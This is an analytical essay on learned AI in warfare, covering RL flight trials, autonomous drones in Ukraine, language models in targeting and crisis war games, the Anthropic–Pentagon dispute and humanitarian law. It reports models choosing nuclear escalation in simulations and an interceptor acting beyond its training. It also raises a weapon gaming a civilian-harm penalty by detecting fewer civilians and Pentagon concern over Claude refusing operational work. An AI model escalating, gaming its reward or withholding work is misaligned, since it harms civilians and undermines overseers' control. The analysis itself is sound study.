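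*AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, from The War Zone, reports that nobody broke the training rules in this campaign, according to DARPA's video about the programme. This is a clear improvement on the simulated fights of 2020, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the learned policies. The agents flew with "safety trips", software limits meant to prevent collisions and other dangerous actions. A policy could therefore finish with no violations either because it never approached a limit or because the software repeatedly held it back. Knowing how often the safety trips intervened would help to distinguish these cases, but officials did not include that number in their public statements.

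The 21 flights also tested different versions of the agents, because engineers reprogrammed them almost daily. The engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, nearly 5,000 per flight on average, and could switch between versions of an agent in the air. Frequent changes let the team fix faults quickly, but results from earlier versions may not apply to later ones, as with any retrained policy. Valpiani noted that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine-learning agents for flight-critical systems.

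The agent flying the X-62A received its opponent's data directly and still did not have to find the opponent with the aircraft's own sensors. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, by the test pilot Gregory Search (2025), explains that this data came to fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors could produce megabits of data every second. The tests also left out jamming, uncooperative opponents and missions other than air combat. Search was arguing for his own training program, but his description of the X-62A's limits fits the official accounts.

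Brandon Tseng, co-founder of Shield AI, which bought Heron in 2021, told The War Zone that the company's fighter-jet AI wins 99.9 per cent of engagements. He did not say who the opponents were, how many fights there were or whether they took place in a simulator, so this figure cannot be compared with the secret results of the X-62A.

It is also unclear how much of the software that flew was trained on rewards. Officials usually spoke of "AI" or "machine learning", terms that cover training on examples as well as on rewards. One team, from the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a liquid time-constant network, a type of network structure that engineers can train either way.

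### Centaur and later flights

On 2 May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A while AI flew it, according to Johns Hopkins APL. The flight was a public show of confidence, but one more flight adds little to the evidence on reliability.

In June 2025, the Swedish aircraft maker Saab and the German defence company Helsing announced that Helsing's Centaur agent had flown a Gripen E fighter three times between 28 May and 3 June. Centaur, which Helsing trains by RL, flew combat manoeuvres at distances beyond a pilot's sight and told the pilot on board when to fire. At such distances, success depends more on what the sensors detect and when each side fires than on the precise aim that won the AlphaDogfight Trials. One flight was against a real Gripen D. This account comes from the two companies, and three flights are too few to estimate how often the agent would fail.

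Autonomous flight has since become more common. Two American drones designed to accompany crewed fighters, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. This does not mean that RL has become more common, because software can fly an aircraft from take-off to landing with rules that engineers wrote by hand.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) also describes tests on the X-62A. The aircraft's run-time safety limits passed all 14 test points in a week of flying, even when the pilot tried to break the limits. Because a human was at the controls, the tests do not show how well the limits would work with a learned policy.

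*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes flight tests of a learned controller. The first attempts to intercept a target failed, and the researchers could not tell whether the controller or the system that located the target was at fault. To remove perception from the test, they gave the controller the position of a virtual target. The controller then intercepted it, and the researchers concluded that the controller had transferred successfully from simulation. They report six engagements with a stationary target and eight with a moving one.

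In three of the six stationary-target engagements, the real aircraft also turned aggressively after passing through the virtual target, to bring it back into view. Simulated engagements had ended when the aircraft reached the target, so the policy had received no feedback on what to do next, and its behaviour was an extension of what it had learned for other situations. Designers could add flight after interception to the simulator or hand control to another program once the aircraft passes the target.

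### A ground vehicle under cyber-attack

In *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles*, the Norwegian defence researchers Madsen, Grov and colleagues (2024) trained RL agents to keep a THeMIS moving during a cyber-attack. The THeMIS is a tracked ground vehicle that Ukraine has used for evacuating casualties and clearing routes. In the scenario, an attacker already had access to the vehicle's systems and could, for example, switch on the brake or cut the power. The researchers assumed that other software had detected the attack, and the agent had to undo the damage.

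The simulated journey required 800 steps of driving, with a limit of 1,800 steps overall. The agent earned 1 point for each step the vehicle was driving, and 1 more if it left the systems alone. A 10-point penalty for interfering with a moving vehicle discouraged needless repairs. When the vehicle was stationary, the agent lost 1 point per step, or 2 if it did nothing. It earned 50 points for arriving and lost 10 for running out of time.

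Madsen and colleagues compared Q-learning with a deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces Q-learning's table of estimates with a neural network. In the tests below, an attack had a 10 per cent chance at each step, and each result is an average of three runs.

| Test | Method | Average reward | Average steps used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three components | Q-learning | −181 | 1,610 |
| Three components | DQN | −108 | 1,587 |
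| Six components | Q-learning | −410 | 1,760 |
| Six components | DQN | −262 | 1,742 |

The researchers call both methods successful, and in a separate test with more frequent attacks Q-learning clearly did better than random actions. But these scores are low by the study's own reward. An undisturbed journey would earn about 1,650 points in 800 steps, and a journey in which the agent repaired each attack in a single step would take roughly 900 steps. The agents used almost all the time available, and their negative totals mean that the vehicle often stood still or that the agents often interfered when they should not have. It is also unclear whether the vehicle always arrived, because there were only three runs and the averages were so close to the time limit.

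The team then connected the agents to a real THeMIS for two days and spent the first mainly fixing errors. The agents' commands reached the vehicle and changed its state as intended, but the vehicle lurched between accelerating and braking because attacks and repairs followed each other faster than its tracks could respond. The simple simulator had no such delay, since its vehicle was driving as soon as its state changed to "driving".

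The researchers successfully connected a learned policy to a military vehicle. They did not measure how often the real vehicle met its objective or compare the two methods on that vehicle, so the test does not show whether the policy protects a mission. They also expect that writing a reward will be harder for missions with conflicting aims. For example, a slow journey might be better for a casualty on board than a jolting one, but their reward counted only movement and arrival.

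### Swarms and war games

A swarm makes it harder to design a reward, because the designers want a good result from the group but have to train its members. Suppose ten drones search ten areas, and all receive one point for each area that any of them covers. If two drones search the same area and one area goes unsearched, every drone receives 9 points, including the two that duplicated each other's work. A "difference reward" instead pays drone $i$ for what it adds:

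$$D_i = G(\text{all drones}) - G(\text{all drones except } i)$$

Here $G$ is the number of areas covered. Each of the eight drones working alone receives 1 point, while the two in the same area receive nothing, because either one alone would have covered it. The difference reward reflects each drone's own choice more closely, but designers need a simulator that can calculate what would have happened without that drone.

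Most published work on RL for swarms takes place in simulation, where no real drones are lost. Search describes DARPA's plans to study air combat between several learning agents with incomplete information, which would remove two of the AlphaDogfight Trials' simplifications. A swarm in service does not need RL, however, because people can assign each drone an area before launch or write rules that keep drones apart.

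RL agents have also carried out simulated air missions for planners. Pope and colleagues cite a 2020 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that tested several RL methods in AFSIM, the US Air Force's mission simulator, and found that agents could learn to cooperate. An agent used this way suggests a plan that people can examine before they act on it, and it controls no weapon.

The plan may still depend on mistakes in the simulator. Suppose 100 plans are equally good in reality, and the simulator scores each with a random error whose standard deviation is 10 points. On average, the plan with the highest score will look about 25 points better than it is, because choosing the highest score favours plans with large positive errors. A more thorough search increases this overestimate. Planners can reduce the problem by testing the chosen plan in a different simulator or against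 people who try to defeat it. Recent war-game research often uses language models instead, which have their own problems.

### Chinese research

The most detailed public evidence from China is in academic papers. In 2019, Yang and colleagues at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an trained a deep Q-network to choose among standard manoeuvres in a simulated dogfight. In 2021, Sun and colleagues used self-play to train several agents to select basic manoeuvres, such as climbing and turning, and then adjust how they flew them. Pope and colleagues, who reviewed this work, criticise most deep RL studies of air combat for limiting the agent to high-level choices or using simulators that bear little resemblance to real flight. They were presenting a rival system, but the comparison was reasonable given the simulator they used.

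Reports about the Chinese military contain less technical detail. The state-run newspaper Global Times reported in 2021 that an AI opponent had beaten a prize-winning air force pilot in a simulator. In 2023, the South China Morning Post described a test by Chinese researchers in which a small AI-controlled aircraft took about 90 seconds to defeat one flown remotely by a person. These reports suggest that China has had similar aims to DARPA's programme, but outsiders cannot use them to compare the two countries' agents.

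### The drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026, reports emerged that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut, Ukraine, about two years earlier. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that a group of ten drones struck a field and killed at least two combatants. He thinks these were probably the first such deaths.

Most of what is known comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. He said that AI identified the targets and that, after launch, "everything will be dead" in the selected area. *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, a commentary by the researcher Ayeza Areej in Homeland Security Newswire, adds that the drones had lost or been cut off from their communications link and relied on onboard software. Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in the technology, so his account is better evidence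 of how the developers describe the drones than of how accurately the drones chose targets.

None of these details points to RL. A developer could produce the same behaviour with an image-recognition network trained on labelled pictures and a guidance program written by engineers:

1. People select an area and launch the drones towards it.
2. On arrival, each drone's network searches the camera image for objects like those labelled as targets in its training pictures.
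3. If its confidence passes a set threshold, the guidance program steers the drone to keep the object in view until impact.

In this arrangement, nobody has trained the drone to maximise the number of people it kills, and it receives no reward for a hit. Ten drones could follow these steps without exchanging any information, so the word "swarm" does not necessarily mean that they learned to cooperate.

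The danger depends heavily on what the network recognises and where people send it. Suppose it detects human figures but cannot tell soldiers from civilians. In an area with 20 soldiers and nobody else, it can select only soldiers. If five civilians enter, one in five of the people it might select is a civilian, although the network works as before. Civilians' safety then depends on the choice of area and on whether anyone can call off the attack.

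### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia region. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. Investigators found a commercially available Nvidia chip that the drone used to steer itself, and they found no link to an operator. Areej reports that the drone had cameras but apparently no antenna for communicating with an operator, so Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that it was fully autonomous.

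The hardware supports the conclusion that nobody was steering the drone when it struck, but it reveals little about how the software was trained, because an Nvidia chip can run either a network that recognises fuel tanks or an RL policy. The contents of the drone's memory would reveal more. A network that puts boxes and labels on objects in an image probably learned from labelled pictures. If the network instead turns camera images directly into steering commands, only its training records would show whether it learned from examples or from reward.

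Recognition and programmed guidance are enough to explain the published details of this case too. The drone apparently failed to fly over an obstacle while on a mission that people had chosen. It need not have pursued an unintended goal or even mistaken the civilians for a target. An RL controller could have made the same error, but nothing published so far suggests that the drone used one.

In her commentary, Areej notes that neither case involved AI adapting to battlefield data. She is concerned about future weapons that keep learning after testing. In the other commentary, Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes more broadly that machine-learning systems adapt in real time and can exploit opportunities their designers did not foresee, citing OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment. The agents in that experiment learned from reward, so their behaviour is a reason to be careful with RL in weapons, but it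 is not evidence about a drone that may contain only an image-recognition network and a guidance program.

### Which problems come from reward?

One way to check whether training on reward is the main cause of a problem is to imagine the same system with a controller that engineers wrote by hand. If the problem would still be there, reward is not the main cause.

| What happened | Likely cause | Would a hand-written controller avoid it? |
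|---|---|---|
| Lockheed's shooting policies attacked head-on | Reward for aim from any direction, with no term for collisions | Yes, unless engineers chose the same tactic |
| The interceptor turned sharply after passing a virtual target | Training ended at the target | Probably, if engineers specified what to do next |
| The THeMIS lurched | The simulator left out mechanical delays | Not if engineers had relied on the same simulator |
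| The Zaporizhzhia drone exploded near civilians | It failed to clear a building, and nobody could intervene | Not necessarily |

Reward training is most clearly responsible for the head-on attacks. The developers can identify the term in the reward formula that allowed the attacks, and could discourage them by changing it. The interceptor's turn also came from training, but the fault lay more in the situations that training covered than in the reward. A better simulator would help the THeMIS whether engineers trained its controller or wrote it themselves.

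For the drones used in Ukraine, the more urgent questions are what their networks recognise, how often they are wrong, and whether anyone can stop an attack when civilians appear. These questions would remain if developers replaced RL with supervised learning. Restoring an operator's contact with the drone would not correct a bad reward, but it might allow someone to prevent the resulting harm.

The distinction could matter less in future weapons. The interceptor's designers separated its learned controller from the system that locates the target, which let them identify which part was failing. If a developer instead used RL to train one network to go from camera images to an attack, a mistaken strike might result from poor recognition, a faulty reward or both, and investigators would find it harder to determine the cause.

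## What do language-model agents change in military operations?

Some drones in Ukraine have killed people without an operator, using software that may never have been trained with RL. Developers do use RL in the last stages of training language models, but the models that armed forces use do not steer weapons. They read reports, draft plans and suggest targets, and people decide what to do with the results. A model becomes an agent when software lets it take several steps by itself, such as searching a database, comparing what it finds and writing a recommendation.

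Run-time assurance can keep a drone inside its permitted area, but it cannot protect a clinic in that area if a language model has described it as a barracks.

### From a summary to a strike

Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, warns that a partly invented intelligence assessment could feed into a targeting recommendation, which someone then approves in seconds. She argues for binding rules on such systems and does not cite a case in which this happened. An imaginary case shows how it could:

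1. A model summarises 200 reports about a district. An old report calls one building a barracks, and a newer one says that a clinic has moved in. The summary mentions only the barracks.
2. A second program uses the summary to draw up a list of targets and includes the building.
3. A model writes a one-page case for the strike, without the date of the old report.
4. An officer compares the page with the summary, finds that they agree and approves the strike.

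The officer checked the recommendation, but against a document containing the same mistake. Suppose planners propose 1,000 targets a day, 20 of them are wrong, and each of two reviewers misses one wrong target in ten. If the reviewers err independently, both will miss the same wrong target one time in 100, so one gets through about every five days. If both rely on the same summary, the second may miss everything the first missed, in which case two get through every day. A further reviewer helps only by going back to the original reports, which takes time, and automation bias makes people less likely to do it.

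Training a model on users' approval could make the third step worse because of the risk Mitchell and colleagues raised about confident summaries. A model can also omit or invent facts for reasons unrelated to RL. A tired staff officer can make the same errors, but a model produces far more pages for people to check.

### What is known about the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The clearest official statement about AI in the war came in October, when a Pentagon spokesperson said that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. This confirms that the department had been using them, but not what it used them for. Hehir writes that American officials have confirmed using AI to assist airstrikes in Iran, though she neither names nor quotes the officials.

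Several people familiar with the matter, including former defence officials and contractors, told the BBC that the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude for research, intelligence analysis and operations against Iran. Many of the sources for the report, which MyJoyOnline republished as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, spoke anonymously. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, a platform run by the company Palantir that organises the Pentagon's intelligence.

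According to TVN24's Polish summary of the same report, *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, analysts used Maven to look through satellite images and drone footage. The data then went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. Nobody in these accounts says that Claude approved or launched a strike.

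Hehir reports that the US and Israel claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in the first four days, an average of 1,000 a day, or one every 86 seconds. This matches a reported figure of 1,000 targets in 24 hours, but an average can't confirm the count for any particular day. Neither figure shows how many targets a language model suggested or how long anyone spent on each.

A high rate of strikes does not prove that approvals were hurried. About 63 people, each working one eight-hour shift, could spend half an hour on each of 1,000 targets. A large headquarters could manage that, and planners could have prepared many targets before the war. Hehir also writes that the US reportedly aims for 1,000 strikes in one hour. At that rate, half-hour reviews would take 500 people working at once, unless staff had reviewed the targets in advance.

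The worst reported error of the war was the bombing of a school in Minab, which killed nearly 200 children and teachers. Hehir mentions it as an example of acting quickly on faulty intelligence, but acknowledges that most of the blame has fallen on human error. The bombing is not evidence that a language model failed. Investigators may be unable to establish whether AI contributed to such errors. The Pentagon has said, for example, that it cannot determine whether AI played a part in strikes in Iraq in 2024. Without records of what a model recommended, nobody can calculate how often its recommendations are wrong.

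### Language models in war games

Researchers outside the military have studied simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model govern eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. On each turn, each copy chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers did not tell the models that this was a simulation. They tested five models in three scenarios, running each combination ten times.

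They scored every action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack, and added up each country's scores for the turn. The table gives results for the neutral scenario, in which no country had attacked another beforehand.

| Model | Trained with RLHF | Violent non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| Claude 2.0 | Yes | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
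| Llama-2-Chat | Yes | 2.58% | 0.20% | 4.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 2.00% | 0.21% | 20.9 |
| GPT-4-Base | No | 5.65% | 7.08% | 19.1 |

GPT-4-Base chose nuclear attacks more than 30 times as often as any other model. It justified one of them this way: "We have it! Let's use it." Stanford HAI's policy brief on the study (2024) calls GPT-4-Base the most escalatory and unpredictable model. That is true of the gravest actions, but GPT-3.5 had a slightly higher average escalation score in all three scenarios. GPT-4-Base took only about half as many actions as GPT-3.5, so its nuclear attacks added less to its total score than their frequency suggests.

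The models trained with RLHF were also hard to predict. In some runs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score rose by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no reliable pattern behind these jumps.

### Did reward cause the escalation?

GPT-4-Base, the model without RLHF, was not among the calmest. This counts against blaming escalation on reward training alone, and it suggests that RLHF may have made the other models safer. But the study does not isolate RLHF's effect, because GPT-4-Base also lacked instruction tuning, which developers can do by supervised learning. Its prompts also had to be shorter, so the researchers left out the record of past actions, although their tests of different prompts did not significantly change the results. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both had RLHF, so it cannot explain why GPT-3.5 was much more aggressive.

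In a cleaner experiment, researchers would fine-tune one base model to follow instructions, train a copy of it further by RL, and test both versions in the same games.

Rivera and colleagues suggest another possible cause, which they did not test. Scholars of international relations write more about how countries escalate than about how they de-escalate, and the models probably learned from that writing. An essay from the Carnegie Council (2024) adds text-based role-playing games as a likely influence. In both explanations, the problem comes from pre-training. According to the essay, developers could train a model to be pacifist but couldn't guarantee that it would be for every possible input, and a few words of gibberish might be enough to make it escalate.

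The result for GPT-4-Base also provides little evidence about newer kinds of RL. RLHF may favour restraint, whereas rewards for completing checkable tasks might favour winning. None of Rivera's models can be used to test that possibility.

### A nuclear crisis with a deadline

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in a larger game. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both players predicted the other's action, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a more severe one to simulate an accident, and only that player knew about the change.

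| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is misleading because it counts accidents as well as deliberate choices. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, but both times it had chosen a lesser action and the program raised it to that level. Gemini reached all-out nuclear war once, and did so deliberately.

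GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games with deadlines. A tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have expected restraint, as the other models wrongly did. In one game, after GPT-5.2 had held back for 18 turns, Gemini predicted that it would stay below the nuclear threshold on the next and final turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so time pressure may not explain the whole change.

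No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing. Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier to learn than giving in, or that the models may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The study cannot show whether RL is responsible, because it includes no base model and no version of the same model without RL. It is also small, with each pair of rival models meeting six times.

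The models in both studies acted alone, whereas Maven's models advise people, and an officer can reject a suggestion to escalate. So the games are better evidence that a model's advice can change sharply with the situation than of how often such advice would lead to war.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

Companies and the US government have disagreed about who should set limits on these models. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Anthropic wanted exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, quotes Anthropic's argument that today's most advanced models are not "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons".

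Anthropic does not object to autonomous weapons in principle. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they might prove critical for national defence and offered to help make them more reliable. The article compares them with Waymo's self-driving cars, which work in carefully mapped areas after millions of miles of driving and testing. Language models have no comparable record on a battlefield. This lack of evidence for their reliability supports Anthropic's caution, but it does not establish how often they would fail.

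The Pentagon worried that Claude might refuse to work when lives depended on it. According to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. A commander who plans around a model needs to know whether it will answer, but removing a restriction on use would not make the model better at distinguishing soldiers from civilians.

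Both sides were therefore worried about predictability. Anthropic feared that Claude would act wrongly in a weapon, and the Pentagon feared that Claude would refuse to act. A refusal can come from the model's training or from the company's contract. Testers can look for refusals by the model before an operation, but only an agreement can settle what the company will allow.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

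On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which bars the use of OpenAI's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". OpenAI's July statement of principles also lists bans on mass domestic surveillance and "high-stakes automated decisions", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

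OpenAI says it can enforce the weapons ban by keeping its models in data centres and off "edge devices", such as the computer inside a drone. A drone that depended on a distant model would stop working if an enemy cut the connection. According to The Atlantic, as cited by Transformer, Anthropic rejects this distinction because networks can link drones on a battlefield to data centres. A small program on the drone could recognise the target while a larger model elsewhere planned the attack.

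The agreement requires human control only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires it, so a change in Pentagon policy could weaken this protection. OpenAI also plans to monitor use with classifiers, programs that flag forbidden requests. An unnamed source told The Verge that the classifiers could not confirm whether a person had reviewed a strike. The publication Transformer notes that outsiders have not seen the full contract.

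Both companies' limits on weapons cover only systems that act without human approval, which leaves a large gap. A model that only advises can still put the wrong building on a target list, and a person can approve it, as in the imaginary clinic strike. The reported use of Claude in Maven seems to have been advisory.

### Where the dispute stands

Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply chain risk in two courts, under different laws, and the results conflict. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company and called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order still lets the Pentagon stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

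On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It held that this law does not require hostile intent from a supplier, and that the Pentagon reasonably feared a refusal during operations. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court relied partly on Anthropic's ability to influence Claude through training and updates. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, and Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals.

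On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials filed in support, arguing that the ruling would discourage developers from setting safeguards the Pentagon dislikes (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted a rehearing in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, based on three earlier cases in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive.

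The Pentagon has replaced Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes a fast-tracked move and the early use of "military-tuned" models. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that such models are not "plug and play" and can be painful to remove. A replacement may work in the same software but respond differently to the same reports, so the Pentagon cannot rely on its experience with Claude to predict where the new models will make mistakes.

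## Can an attack by a weapon with learned behaviour be lawful?

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, has no special rules for machine learning. It places duties on the people who plan and launch attacks, whatever weapon they use, and several of these duties require them to foresee what the weapon will do. Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified it, but the main rules also bind all states as customary law.

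### What a commander has to foresee

The first rule, distinction, allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) sets out two conditions for an object to be a military objective. The object must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage at the time. A tank meets the first condition by its nature. A lorry meets it by its use while carrying soldiers to the front, then becomes civilian again. The commander therefore has to foresee what will trigger the weapon and what legal status the target will have at that moment.

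This is hardest when the targets are people. Attackers must spare soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, but a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one preparing to fire it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because France and Belgium treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. IHL gives no formula for this comparison. The commander has to foresee who will be near the target and how much military advantage destroying it will bring when the weapon strikes. Who is nearby depends on where and when that happens. Foreseeable indirect harm also counts, such as a hospital losing power.

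The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, reduce harm to civilians, warn them if circumstances permit, and cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. A commander has to foresee whether anyone will notice a change after launch and be able to act on it. The ICRC says the commander may have to use a different weapon if it would let a person intervene before the strike.

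A commander using an autonomous weapon must make these judgements without knowing which target it will select. In the ICRC's view, each strike is an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. The commander must therefore be satisfied at activation that every possible strike would be lawful, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. Lawyers disagree about when such an attack begins and whether several strikes count as one attack.

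Under the ICRC's reading, a commander cannot rely on the average harm across possible strikes. Suppose a drone is equally likely to strike any one of ten lorries. Nine are parked alone, and the tenth is beside a queue of 20 people. On average, a strike would harm two people, which a commander might consider proportionate, but a strike on the tenth lorry would still have to be lawful on its own. The ICRC accepts that a commander can judge the military advantage of several strikes together if they belong to one concerted attack, such as an attack on the radars of an air-defence system.

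### The same policy at sea and in a town

Suppose engineers use RL to train a drone to search an area, select a target that matches a stored profile and attack it, and then freeze the policy. Two commanders each use the drone for an hour. One sends it over open sea, far from shipping lanes and fishing grounds, to look for a class of enemy warship. The other sends it over a town to look for a type of lorry that the enemy uses to move troops.

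| What the commander has to judge before launch | Warships in an empty sea area | Lorries in a town |
|---|---|---|
| Will a target that matches the profile be a military objective? | Almost certainly | Unknown, because it depends on each lorry's use at the time |
| Will civilians be near the strike? | Probably not, if surveillance is recent | Unknown, because people move about |
| What will the strike be worth? | Roughly known | Unknown, because a lorry may be full of troops or empty |
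| Will the people in the target be surrendering? | Unknown | Unknown |

Both commanders can choose the area, the duration, the target profile and the number of drones. Neither can judge the particular target before launch, but this matters less at sea because almost anything the drone might select would be lawful to attack.

Suppose the policy mistakes one civilian vessel or vehicle in 100 for a target. If there is a 2 per cent chance that a civilian vessel will enter the sea area, the risk of a mistaken attack is one in 5,000. In the town, a drone that passes 300 civilian vehicles has a 95 per cent chance of mistaking at least one for a target, assuming its errors are independent. Trials at sea also would not show that the error rate stays at 1 per cent in a town.

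Even with perfect recognition, the problem in the town would remain, because lorries carrying troops can return to civilian use. If each has a 1 per cent chance per minute of doing so, about 10 per cent of the lorries that were lawful targets at launch will have lost that status after ten minutes, and about 45 per cent after an hour. A shorter mission therefore makes the commander's judgement more reliable without any change to the learned policy.

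For this reason, the ICRC wants treaty limits on how long autonomous weapons operate, how large an area they cover and how many strikes they make. It would also restrict the weapons to targets that are military by nature, in places without civilians. A person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off, as far as feasible.

### The Red Cross case for a ban

The ICRC (2021) recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. An ICRC official repeated in August 2026 that the organisation was not seeking to ban all autonomous weapons, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

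In 2021, the ICRC defined unpredictable weapons as those designed or used so that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". Its 2025 definition also covers how the weapon functions. Users need only a reasonable degree of certainty about the weapon's effects, but they must understand its sensors, its target profile and the risk that it will malfunction.

IHL already prohibits indiscriminate weapons, those that people cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC argues that if a commander cannot anticipate what will trigger a strike, using the weapon amounts to attacking without knowing what it will hit. Afterwards, no one could explain why it struck a particular person, which would make it harder to hold those responsible to account.

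The ICRC lists weapons that incorporate machine learning among those likely to be unpredictable, but its reasons do not justify so broad a category. One reason is that a weapon might change its targeting as it learns during use. A frozen policy does not learn during use. Another reason is that people often cannot see how a neural network reaches its outputs. This is also true of frozen policies, but the commander in the town would face most of the same uncertainty if engineers had written every rule by hand.

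In *Algorithmic fog of war*, Kwik and Van Engers (2021) argue that using fully opaque AI could violate international humanitarian law. They urge states to make systems interpretable during development, even if this reduces performance.

### Is existing law enough?

Michael Schmitt's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) responds to a Human Rights Watch report against "killer robots". Schmitt argues that the report blurs the difference between a weapon that is unlawful in itself and the unlawful use of a lawful one. On this view, the sea and town cases need no new treaty. The drone is the same in both, but the second launch is unlawful, and the commander who ordered it is responsible.

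*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) likewise argues that distinction limits when and where armed forces may use autonomous weapons but cannot justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones.

Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, goes further and suggests that human control could sometimes make compliance worse. Hua endorses a test proposed by the lawyer Alan Schuller, which requires only that the weapon will comply with IHL to a reasonably predictable degree, not that people control it during use. Hua adds that designers might one day program such weapons to minimise civilian harm.

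That proposal would require a reliable measure of civilian harm. If designers penalised a weapon only for harming civilians it detected, the weapon could improve its score by detecting fewer of them. Hua also describes RL systems as training in the environment where they operate, so part of the article's concern about unpredictability does not apply to a policy trained in a simulator and then frozen.

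The ICRC rejects the claim that autonomous weapons might comply with the law better than people. It says the proper comparison is between people who choose specific targets and people who launch weapons without knowing which targets the weapons will strike. This argument is a good answer to the idea that the machine takes over the commander's legal duties, but it is less convincing as a claim about results, since a weapon could in principle harm fewer civilians than a pilot under the same conditions.

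Both sides can agree that existing law forbids the launch over the town, but they disagree about whether states will apply that law consistently without more specific rules. The ICRC notes that states already differ over which limits follow from existing law, and argues that a treaty would clarify those limits. However, a treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

### A good average, with failures nobody can explain

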